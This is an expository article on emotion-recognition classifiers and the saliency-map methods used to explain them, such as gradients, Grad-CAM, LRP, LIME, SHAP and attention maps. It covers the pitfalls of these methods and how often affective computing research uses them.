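# Saliency maps as explanations of emotion recognition systems, and why they are mistaken for understanding

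## Emotion classifiers and what it means to understand one

An emotion classifier is a program that takes in a picture of a face, a video or a voice recording and returns an emotion label, such as "happy" or "angry". Such programs belong to affective computing, the research and engineering of systems that recognise, interpret or respond to human emotion. The part that works from faces is called facial expression recognition (FER). *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, lists uses of FER in pain and depression assessment, driver monitoring, online teaching, advertising and surveillance.

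Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular face was classified as "angry". Researchers usually try to explain the result with a saliency map, a picture that colours the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. For a smiling face, it might colour the area around the mouth. Whether seeing this map helps someone understand the classifier depends on what the classifier does and what counts as understanding.

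### From a face to a score

Software usually alters a photograph before the network receives it. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, trained twelve networks to recognise expressions, and their preparation is typical. Software found the face, located the eyes, rotated the image until they were level, cropped it to the face, converted it to grey and resized it, for most of the networks to 224 by 224 pixels. The network therefore receives a grid of brightness values for the face, without the body, the rest of the room or the other people present.

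All twelve were convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters and often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. This produces a new grid with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a short edge. Each layer has many filters. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns, perhaps the corner of a mouth. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grids by keeping a single value from each small block. Halving the width and height five times reduces a 224 by 224 grid to 7 by 7, in which each cell represents a broad patch of the face.

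The last layer combines these values into one score $z_c$ for each label $c$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Scores of 3 for "happy", 1 for "surprised" and 0 for "angry" become shares of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The shares always add up to one, so a network without a "none of these" label would assign emotions even to a photograph of a teapot.

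During training, the network processes pictures with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make $-\log p_c$ small for the correct label. The standard set-up has no other objective, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label, whether it is a raised lip corner or the studio lighting.

The same methods can process voices. A spectrogram is an image of a recording, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness showing the energy at each point. A mel-spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Other systems use the raw sound wave. For video, many systems label each frame and then smooth the results over time. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Expression Recognition* (Sun and Gao, 2026) combines video and sound. Its system crops each face at three sizes, adds features from the half second of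 sound around the frame, and uses a small network to set the weight of each source.

Their image encoder is a transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other directly. Georgiou and colleagues describe a general move towards transformers and towards models that handle images and language together, though CNNs remain common for still photographs. Whatever its design, a classifier with a fixed list of labels takes in numbers and outputs one score per label.

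### Action units, posed faces and everyday faces

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, divides facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each a visible movement of one muscle or group of muscles. AU1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, AU4 lowers the brows, and AU12 pulls the lip corners, as in a smile. Coders train for weeks, and experts reach agreement of about .80 on individual units. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) stress in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that FACS is purely descriptive. A coder who records AU4 does not judge whether the person is angry, puzzled or facing the sun.

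Separate rules assign emotion words to combinations of action units (AUs). *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) required AU12 for "happy" and both AU23 and AU24, which tighten and press the lips, for "angry". For "surprise" it required either AU1 with AU2, the outer brow raiser, or AU5, which raises the upper eyelid.

CK+ is the best-known collection of posed faces. An experimenter asked adults to perform a series of facial displays for the camera, and the dataset holds 593 short sequences from 123 of them, each running from a neutral face to the peak of the display. In the original version, the emotion labels recorded what the experimenter had requested, even if the face showed something else. Lucey and colleagues rechecked the sequences using the FACS rules and visual inspection, and only 327 of the 593 qualified for an emotion label. A CK+ label is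 therefore close to a description of muscle movements. If the mouth matters when a network trained on CK+ classifies a face as "happy", that is consistent with how the label was assigned.

Everyday images are harder to classify. Aff-Wild2 consists of YouTube videos, many showing people reacting to something. *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition* (2020) reports that it contains 545 videos, 458 people and nearly 2.8 million frames. Faces turn away, blur, or disappear behind hands. Annotators also disagree about how to label such material. Four experts rated Aff-Wild2 for valence (how pleasant the state looks) and arousal (how activated it looks), and their ratings correlated at 0.63 and 0.60 respectively. For AffectNet, a large collection of web photographs, Georgiou and colleagues report that annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the images that two of them had labelled.

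Performance falls on everyday images. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a CNN that takes one image and returns eight scores. It reached 91% accuracy on CK+ images held back from training. The paper gives 52% as the best accuracy then available on Aff-Wild2. Sun and Gao's 2026 system scored 0.391 on the official Aff-Wild2 test, where 1 is a perfect score. The measure balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the results. Accuracy also falls when a classifier trained on one collection of everyday images is tested on another. Georgiou and colleagues cite a network that got about 92% right on the RAF-DB collection after training there, and 76% after training on AffectNet. These errors matter for explanation because users most need to know when to doubt a classifier if it is often wrong.

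### What the labels record

In all of these datasets, the label describes how a face looks to an observer or which rule it satisfies. Georgiou and colleagues define FER this way and distinguish it from inferring what the person feels, which no annotator can see in a photograph. Product descriptions have often treated the two as the same. For example, Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's claim that its emotion service could detect what an individual is feeling.

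Barrett and colleagues examine whether emotions can be inferred from faces. They distinguish reliability, or how often angry people scowl, from specificity, or whether people scowl only when angry. Inferring anger from a scowl requires specificity above all, which most of the studies never measured. Reliability was better documented, but weak. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the kind of smile that textbooks describe as the sign of real happiness, and whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner reported being. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak and depends too much on the situation for anyone to read emotion from the face alone. In their view, commercial systems detect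 facial movements rather than emotions.

Later work has not quite settled the dispute. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of six emotions and found an average co-occurrence of .13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, or .23 when partial expressions were also counted. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression correlated at .30. They concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions do not reliably occur together. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because the association is up to one and a half times the average effect size in social psychology.

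Much of this disagreement is about which standard to use. A correlation of .30 can count as large in social psychology, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, which is far too little for judging one person in one photograph. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a study, with Barrett among the researchers, in which even professional actors deliberately portraying the same emotion moved their faces in many different ways.

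When a classifier outputs "happy, 0.84", the cautious reading is that the picture resembles pictures that annotators called happy. Even a good explanation of that output covers only why the picture got the label, not what the person feels.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2023) describes these as interpretable by design and gives small decision trees and sparse linear models as examples. If a linear model's inputs are action units, anyone can look up how much AU12 adds to the score for "happy". The inputs matter as much as the model, because a reader can interpret a weight on AU12 but not a weight on one pixel or on the 300th number in a voice encoding.

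Post-hoc methods explain an already trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. The most common type is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Most saliency maps are images of these scores, which several quite different procedures can produce. Some networks also compute attention weights as part of their normal operation. Johnson and colleagues classify them as interpretability by design, but note that researchers still disagree about how much the weights explain.

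Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the model labelled this frame of this person "fear", while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Gaya-Morey and colleagues produced 72 global heatmaps, one for each combination of twelve networks and six expressions. The map a user sees next to a photograph is nearly always local, so anyone who draws general conclusions about the model from it is extrapolating from a single case.

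An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, or by its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. Suppose that the "happy" pictures in a training set had brighter backgrounds, and that the network relies on the strip of background left beside the cheek. A map that highlights the mouth would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the strip would be faithful, though many viewers would think the map was wrong. Viewers cannot tell from the map alone whether it is faithful, because they can only compare it with their idea of how people recognise happiness. Gaya-Morey and colleagues point to a well-documented tendency to expect machines to work as human minds do, which makes that comparison more tempting.

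### What a person who understands can do

A plausible saliency map can make people feel they understand a classifier whether or not the map is faithful, so that feeling is poor evidence of understanding. It is safer to define understanding by what people can do after seeing the map.

One ability is to predict the model's output on a new input, which researchers test with forward simulation. Nahulanthran and colleagues asked participants which emotion each face showed and which emotion the model would predict, and they scored understanding by how well the second answer matched the model's actual output. With seven labels, blind guessing would succeed about one time in seven. If the model were always right, participants could ignore the explanation, name the emotion they saw themselves and get an excellent score. A good test therefore includes faces the model misclassified, so that participants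 have to foresee its mistakes to do well. In this test, the model had misclassified half of the 28 faces.

Another goal is to notice when the model is wrong. This calls for appropriate trust, which means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Users' confidence in the model does not by itself measure this. If half the outputs on a set of faces are wrong, a user who accepts every output is right half the time, and so is a user who rejects every output. An explanation that raises acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs alike increases trust without helping people tell the two apart.

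A person who understands the model should also be able to say what change to the input would alter the answer. For example, they should be able to predict whether the model would still answer "happy" if the lips closed over the teeth, if the brows came down, or if someone switched off the lamp behind the head. Anyone can check these predictions by editing the picture and running the network again. Forward simulation does not guarantee this ability. Someone who has noticed that a model answers "neutral" to most faces will predict many outputs correctly without knowing what would change one. A driver would want this ability if the monitor in her car kept classing her as angry, because she would need to know whether the cause was her eyebrows, her glasses or the low sun.

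## How a saliency map of a face is computed

Software computes a saliency map from a trained network, a picture and one label. The user chooses the label, and can request a map for "angry" even if the network classified the face as "happy". Gaya-Morey and colleagues always used the label the network had output, even when it was wrong, because a map for the correct label would not have explained the network's decision.

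The software then assigns each part of the picture a number for its contribution to that label. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is simply its weight times its brightness. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, and there are several defensible ways to calculate its contribution. Some methods compute derivatives inside the network, while others cover parts of the face and run the network again. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that none of them is free of assumptions. Each relies, for instance, on a definition of what it means for part of a picture to be absent.

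### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated the network as if it were linear in the immediate neighbourhood of one picture. The slope of the score at each pixel then serves as that pixel's weight:

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $z_c$ is the score for the label. A slope of 0.02 means that brightening the pixel by a small amount raises the score by about 0.02 times that amount. For colour pictures, the map uses the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Backpropagation, which also computes derivatives during training, computes all the slopes together, so the map requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

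Simonyan and colleagues used the score before softmax. This choice matters because a label's share can also rise when the scores for other labels fall. In the earlier example, where "happy" had a share of 0.84, lowering the score for "surprised" from 1 to 0 would raise that share to 0.91 without changing the score for "happy". A map of the share can therefore highlight pixels that a map of the score does not.

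On a face, a plain gradient map usually looks like a cloud of dots, denser around the eyes and mouth. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such maps as noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, which requires one backward pass per copy. The vertical bars in the formula discard the gradient's sign, so a bright dot could mark a pixel where more light would either raise or lower the score.

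More seriously, a slope describes only small changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient makes $x$ seem nearly irrelevant. A broad smile can likewise push the score for "happy" close to its maximum. Small changes to the teeth and lips then barely alter the score, so the mouth may stay dark in the map even if removing the smile would change the label.

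### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this flattening by adding up slopes along a path. They start from a baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, and fade in the real picture $x$ step by step:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the picture is black and at $\alpha = 1$ it is complete. In the example above, integrated gradients return the full 0.993, because they include the steep part of the curve. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5%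 of the correct value. They advise developers to check the total and compute more gradients if it is off.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how it is distributed over the pixels depends on the baseline and the path. Because each attribution contains the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the network depends on it. With a black baseline, dark eyebrows, pupils and the inside of an open mouth therefore get little or no attribution. With a white baseline, this happens to white teeth instead. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which a zero baseline and an average-picture baseline gave most features attributions of opposite sign. Some variants start from a blurred copy of the same picture, or average the attributions over many training pictures used as baselines.

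The result typically has one value per pixel and follows edges, such as the outline of the lips, more clearly than a plain gradient map does. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a random-noise baseline would be as legitimate as a black one, but that black may give cleaner edges.

### Grad-CAM

The two gradient methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, where each channel (the grid produced by one filter) responds to a larger pattern and still records roughly where it occurred. Grad-CAM first gives each channel $A^k$ a weight, the average slope of the score over all $Z$ cells of its grid. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU:

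$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a tiny network has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, with the brows in the top row and the mouth in the bottom row. Channel 1 responds to something in the mouth and has a mean gradient of 0.5 for "happy". Channel 2 responds to something in the brows and has a mean gradient of −0.2, so it counts against "happy". The calculation is:

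$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&4\end{bmatrix} - 0.2\begin{bmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}-0.6&-0.2\\1&2\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The picture no longer shows the evidence against "happy" in the top row. A viewer sees heat on the mouth and none on the brows, as if the brows had made no difference.

Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted to find the regions that support a label, and they argued that negative regions probably belong to other categories in the picture. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat next to a dog, where the dog's pixels may count against "cat", but less so for a face, where the brows and the mouth belong to the same expression. Lowered brows above a smile may be what a user most needs to know about.

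#### What a 7 by 7 grid can resolve

Grad-CAM takes little computation, needing only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its map is only as fine as the chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained maps of 14 by 14 cells from two older networks, and many later networks end with a 7 by 7 grid. If a face image of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then stretches the map's 49 numbers over the image's 50,176 pixels.

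Bilinear interpolation is the usual way to stretch the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the picture. It fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the neighbouring cells. In the 2 by 2 example, the centre of the picture would get 0.75, the average of 0, 0, 1 and 2, although no cell has that value. This is why a Grad-CAM map of a face usually looks like one or two soft blobs over the mouth or eyes. Most of the smooth heatmap is interpolation, and the fading from the lip to the cheek does not show how the network treats the pixels in between. A single cell can contain a lip corner, part of the cheek and the fold between them, so the map cannot separate lip tightening (AU23) from lip pressing (AU24).

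Stretching also assumes that each cell depends on the pixels directly underneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this on networks that classify objects and networks that identify people by their faces. They picked one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and altered the picture in small steps to bring that cell's activity towards zero. The pixels that had to change were the ones the cell depended on. In a shallow face network, these pixels lay roughly under the cell, but in deeper networks, cells in the top row depended on pixels in the middle of the face. A hot spot on the forehead could therefore come from the eyes or nose. Zhang and Günther did not test expression classifiers, but many of these use similar deep convolutional designs, so the same displacement is likely.

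Averaging the slopes over the grid can also lose information if the network feeds the separate cells into further layers. One channel may then raise the score for "happy" at the mouth and lower it at the brows, and the average can cancel the two effects. A variant named HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own slope. If the network instead averages each channel and then applies a single linear layer, the slope is the same in every cell, so averaging the slopes loses nothing. Eight of the twelve networks that Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained end this way.

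### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer until every pixel has a portion. A unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ to the units below it in proportion to what each contributed:

$$c_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j s_{ij} R_j$$

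Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. Their product $c_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is its share of all the contributions that unit $j$ received. If a unit with relevance 2 received contributions of 3 and 1, the units that sent them get 1.5 and 0.5, so the total is still 2.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so the same relevance of 2 would become 60 and −58. Practical versions therefore add a small constant to the denominator or favour positive contributions, and often use different rules in different layers. A reader cannot tell from the name LRP alone which calculation produced a map. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) mentions further problems in networks with sigmoid or tanh units,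 which squash their input into a fixed range. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP attributions. A user who wants to know how a classifier responds to faces would get two different explanations of the same behaviour.

LRP takes about as much computation as a plain gradient and also gives a value for every pixel. On faces it tends to produce thin lines along the eyelids, brows and lips, often with one colour for positive relevance and another for negative. *EVO-LRP* (2025), which proposes an improved version, notes that standard LRP can produce much the same map whichever class is being explained. If that happens with an expression classifier, clear lines around the mouth in the map for "happy" do little to explain why the network did not output "surprised".

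### LIME

All the methods above need access to the inside of the network. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only its outputs, so it also works on a commercial service that returns nothing but labels and probabilities. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text, images and other data. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the image version into three steps:

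1. An algorithm groups neighbouring pixels that look alike into segments, also called superpixels.
2. The software makes many copies of the picture, hides a random selection of segments in each, and records the network's output for every copy.
3. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which segments were visible.

The fit minimises a weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_m w_m z'_m\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

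In this formula, $z$ is a copy of the picture with some segments hidden, and $z'_m$ is 1 if segment $m$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original picture, as measured by the distance $D$. The fitted number $w_m$ determines the colour of segment $m$. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited how many segments could have a non-zero $w_m$, and their image examples showed only segments that supported the label.

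Gaya-Morey and colleagues cut each face into about 30 segments and ran the network on 1,000 copies per explanation. They explained 600 pictures for each of 60 trained networks, or about 36 million runs in total. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. Hardware has improved, but LIME still needs hundreds or thousands of runs per explanation, while Grad-CAM needs about one. Because the copies are generated randomly, repeating the LIME procedure gives slightly different weights.

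The typical LIME map is a patchwork, perhaps with one bright piece on the mouth and a dimmer one beside the nose. With 30 segments on a 224-pixel face, the average segment covers about 1,670 pixels, which is more than a cell of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid, although the sharp borders make the LIME map look more precise. The segmentation algorithm draws those borders before the network processes any of the copies.

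Segments cannot capture some influences on a model's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no selection of segments explains the answer. An expression classifier that responds to the overall brightness of a photograph would pose the same problem.

### SHAP

SHAP, which stands for Shapley additive explanations, also hides and reveals parts of the input, but takes its rule for dividing the credit from game theory. The Shapley value was originally a way to share the winnings of a team among players who contribute different amounts in different combinations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the features of a model. For $M$ segments, the value of segment $i$ is:

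$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when segment $i$ is added to a set $S$ of visible segments. The fraction weights these changes so that their sum is an average over every order in which the segments could be added.

Suppose a face is divided into two segments, the mouth and the eyes, and the system's output for "happy" is 0.8 with both visible, 0.5 with only the mouth, 0.2 with only the eyes and 0.1 with neither. The mouth adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The eyes add 0.1 if revealed first and 0.3 if revealed second, so their Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

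With 30 segments there are more than a billion combinations, so nobody computes the exact values for a face this way. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit like LIME's also gives Shapley values if it uses different weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of visible segments. A copy with one visible segment out of 30 gets a weight of 1/30, while one with 15 visible gets less than a billionth. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original, whereas this version, called KernelSHAP, also gives high weight to copies that are almost entirely hidden. The two methods can therefore produce different maps from the same segments and network outputs. KernelSHAP still samples combinations, so it needs about as much computation as LIME.

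Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties they consider desirable. One is that the attributions add up to the output. Another is that a segment's attribution must not fall if its effect on the output grows or stays the same in every combination. The proof is a strong argument for the Shapley rule, but it applies only after someone has decided what the segments are and what hiding one means. On a face, SHAP maps made this way resemble LIME's patchwork, usually with a second colour for segments that lower the output.

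### Cutting up and covering a face

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls segmentation crucial to the result, because LIME identifies relevant areas by hiding segments. LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift, but Gaya-Morey and colleagues used SLIC. Both group pixels by appearance and position, without using any information about anatomy. In a grey picture with soft lighting, the lower lip and chin may end up in one segment, and the map then colours both even if the network used only the lip. If the algorithm instead divides the mouth into four segments, hiding any one of them may hardly change the output, and each may look less important than the whole mouth would.

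A hidden segment also has to be filled with something, because a network cannot process a picture with missing pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues used black. Lundberg and Lee describe using the average of neighbouring pixels. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares introduce sharp edges, which may resemble features of some class. An expression classifier might treat a black patch over the mouth as a mouth wide open in surprise. Zhang and Günther also warn that blurring may remove too little, since modern networks still perform well on very blurred pictures.

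The fill can change the map considerably. Suppose the two-segment example used black patches, and that blurring instead gives outputs of 0.7 with only the mouth clear, 0.3 with only the eyes clear, and 0.3 with neither. The output for the complete face is still 0.8. The Shapley value of the mouth falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and that of the eyes falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The eyes would now be almost invisible in the map, even though the network and the face are the same.

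More realistic fills also cause problems. Software could replace the hidden mouth with mouths from randomly chosen faces, but this would produce combinations that may not have appeared in the network's training data, such as a broad smile under a scowl. If the software instead used only mouths that suit the visible part of the face, it would add a smile to a face with raised cheeks, and the map could credit the cheeks even if the network used only the mouth. Researchers disagree about which of these approaches is right, according to Sarpong and Commey, who recommend that every study state its choice.

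### Attention weights shown as maps

Transformers offer what seems to be a ready-made map. Such a network cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel face becomes 14 by 14 patches. In each layer, every patch collects information from the others, and attention weights set the proportions:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ are tables of numbers that the network computes for the patches, and $d$ is the length of one row in either table. Each row of $A$ adds up to one. Many transformers have an extra slot that gathers information for the final answer, and researchers often display that slot's row of $A$ as a heatmap.

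A transformer has many layers, and each usually contains several sets of attention weights, so someone has to choose or combine them. A common method, attention rollout, multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{l} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the information each patch keeps from the previous layer. The network already computes the weights during its normal forward pass, so the map requires almost no extra computation.

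Neither formula includes a label, so the map for "happy" is the same as the map for "angry" and cannot explain why the network scored one higher than the other. Sundararajan and colleagues also objected that attention alone is an incomplete explanation, because information reaches the output by other routes. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which quite different attention weights produced nearly the same predictions. They also cite a defence of attention as one plausible explanation among several. To produce maps that depend on the label, researchers have extended LRP to carry the score back through the attention weights and the other layers of a transformer.

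Attention maps of faces usually look blocky or speckled, with bright patches on the eyes or mouth and sometimes isolated ones on the hair or background. The review *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) describes a comparison in which, for some expressions, a standard vision transformer gave weight to the edges of the picture, while ResNet18, a convolutional network, relied on broad regions of the face. However, Grad-CAM produced the ResNet18 maps, and its coarse grid makes regions look broad in any network.

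### From scores to a picture

To turn a method's scores into an image, most software first divides them by the largest one, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The Grad-CAM results $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$ and $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0.01&0.02\end{bmatrix}$ therefore both become $\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0.5&1\end{bmatrix}$ and produce the same picture. On a rainbow colour scale, the highest-scoring spot is always red, even if the network detected hardly any evidence for the label. The scale's jumps from green to yellow to red can also make a gradual change look like a border.

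Many displays also show only the scores above a threshold. In the scaled example, a threshold of 0.15 keeps both bottom cells, while one of 0.7 keeps only the right-hand cell, so half of the mouth disappears. Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of the maximum score when they drew boxes around objects. Zhang and Günther found that the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the marked objects in photographs fell from 39% at a threshold of 0.3 to 10% at 0.7. For their user study, Nahulanthran and colleagues converted LIME, SHAP and gradient explanations into masked pictures in the same format. This makes the methods easier to compare, but a mask only shows or hides each region, so viewers can't see how scores differ among the visible regions.

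How much to smooth the map is another choice. Zhang and Günther blurred the pixel-level map of one face by different amounts. With little blur the map was noisy, with moderate blur it formed clear areas around the nose and mouth, and with heavy blur it covered almost the whole face. They chose a moderately strong blur, partly to make their maps comparable with Grad-CAM's.

An overlay puts the map's colours on top of the photograph, so the viewer sees facial detail that the map does not have. A round blob over the mouth seems to pick out the lips because the lips show through it. In one style, Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the photograph by the attributions, which leaves dark parts of the face dark whatever their score. In another, they placed green for positive and red for negative attributions over a grey picture, which preserves the sign. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened Grad-CAM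 by multiplying its coarse map by a fine edge map from another gradient method. The crisp lines in the combined picture come from the edge map, which they report is nearly identical for different labels.

Averaging the maps of many faces produces a global map. Gaya-Morey and colleagues located 68 landmarks on each face, added 21 points around the border, and connected the points to divide the picture into triangles. They then warped every LIME map so that eyes, noses and mouths fell in the same places, and averaged 500 maps for each network and expression. Across all twelve networks, the average map for "happiness" was strongest on the mouth, and the one for "disgust" on the nose and mouth. The map for "surprise" highlighted the eyes and the area around the mouth, while the one for "anger" was spread over most of the face.

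These averages are less affected by any single segmentation, but they hide differences between faces. An average of 0.5 on the brows could mean the brows mattered moderately in every picture, or that they were decisive in half the pictures and irrelevant in the rest. The wide spread for "anger" could come from a network that uses the whole face each time, or from one that uses the brows on some faces and the mouth on others.

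## How saliency maps became the usual explanation in affective computing

The methods above differ in their arithmetic, but nearly all of them end in the same kind of picture. The most detailed counts of how often affective computing uses it come from Johnson and colleagues, who searched three databases in November 2022 for papers that combined emotion recognition with interpretability. After removing duplicates they had 273 articles. They read 65 of these in full and kept 29, all from 2018 to 2022. The 29 papers explained their models in the following ways:

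| Kind of explanation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution (post-hoc) | 13 |
| Attention weights (by design) | 5 |
| Simple models, such as decision trees (by design) | 3 |
| Other interpretable designs | 6 |
| Scores for concepts that people define in advance (post-hoc) | 1 |
| Estimates of the model's uncertainty (post-hoc) | 1 |

Feature attribution accounts for 13 of the 15 post-hoc papers, and attention for 5 of the 14 that are interpretable by design. Only some of these explanations are saliency maps drawn over a face. Nine of the 13 attribution papers explained models that take raw images. The other four used extracted measurements, such as action units or voice features, whose scores suit a bar chart. Two of the five attention papers drew maps over faces, while three weighted words, moments or whole sources such as sound and text. Counting one more paper, whose network mapped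 importance over facial landmarks, about a dozen of the 29 papers marked the important parts of a face. That is fewer than the 18 that used attribution or attention, but still far more than used any alternative.

Few of the papers checked whether their explanations worked. Most presented and discussed a handful of examples, and one discussed a single example. Four involved users in the evaluation, and one measured the validity of its explanations without users. Johnson and colleagues concluded that researchers assumed their methods were interpretable.

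The same group, joined by Jonas Paletschek, later carried out a wider search. In *Explainable AI for Audio and Visual Affective Computing*, Johnson, Hakobyan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,190 articles from four databases and included 65. They described some encouraging developments but again found only a limited set of methods. In *Assessing Mental Health with AI*, an interview published by TRR 318, a German research centre on explanation, Johnson said that without better evaluations, designers have no clear information on which explanations work best for emotion recognition. Kus, Koçak and Keles (2026), in *A systematic review of vision transformer and explainable AI advances*, covered research on expression recognition from 2021 to 2025 and still listed limited progress in explainability among the field's main problems.

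Both reviews by Johnson's group cover only papers that advertise interpretability. For the 2023 review, a paper had to list it among its contributions. This excludes papers that promote a more accurate classifier and add a heatmap near the end, as well as papers that explain nothing. The counts therefore show which methods researchers choose when they set out to explain an emotion classifier, but not how many classifiers come with an explanation.

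### From filters to a routine figure

Early work on expression networks examined what a network had learned in general, rather than why it gave one face a particular label. Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, trained a small CNN on CK+ and picked 10 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. For each filter, they found the ten training images that activated it most and traced the strongest response back to the pixels. The resulting visualizations showed parts of faces, such as stretched lips or a wrinkled nose, many of which resembled action units.

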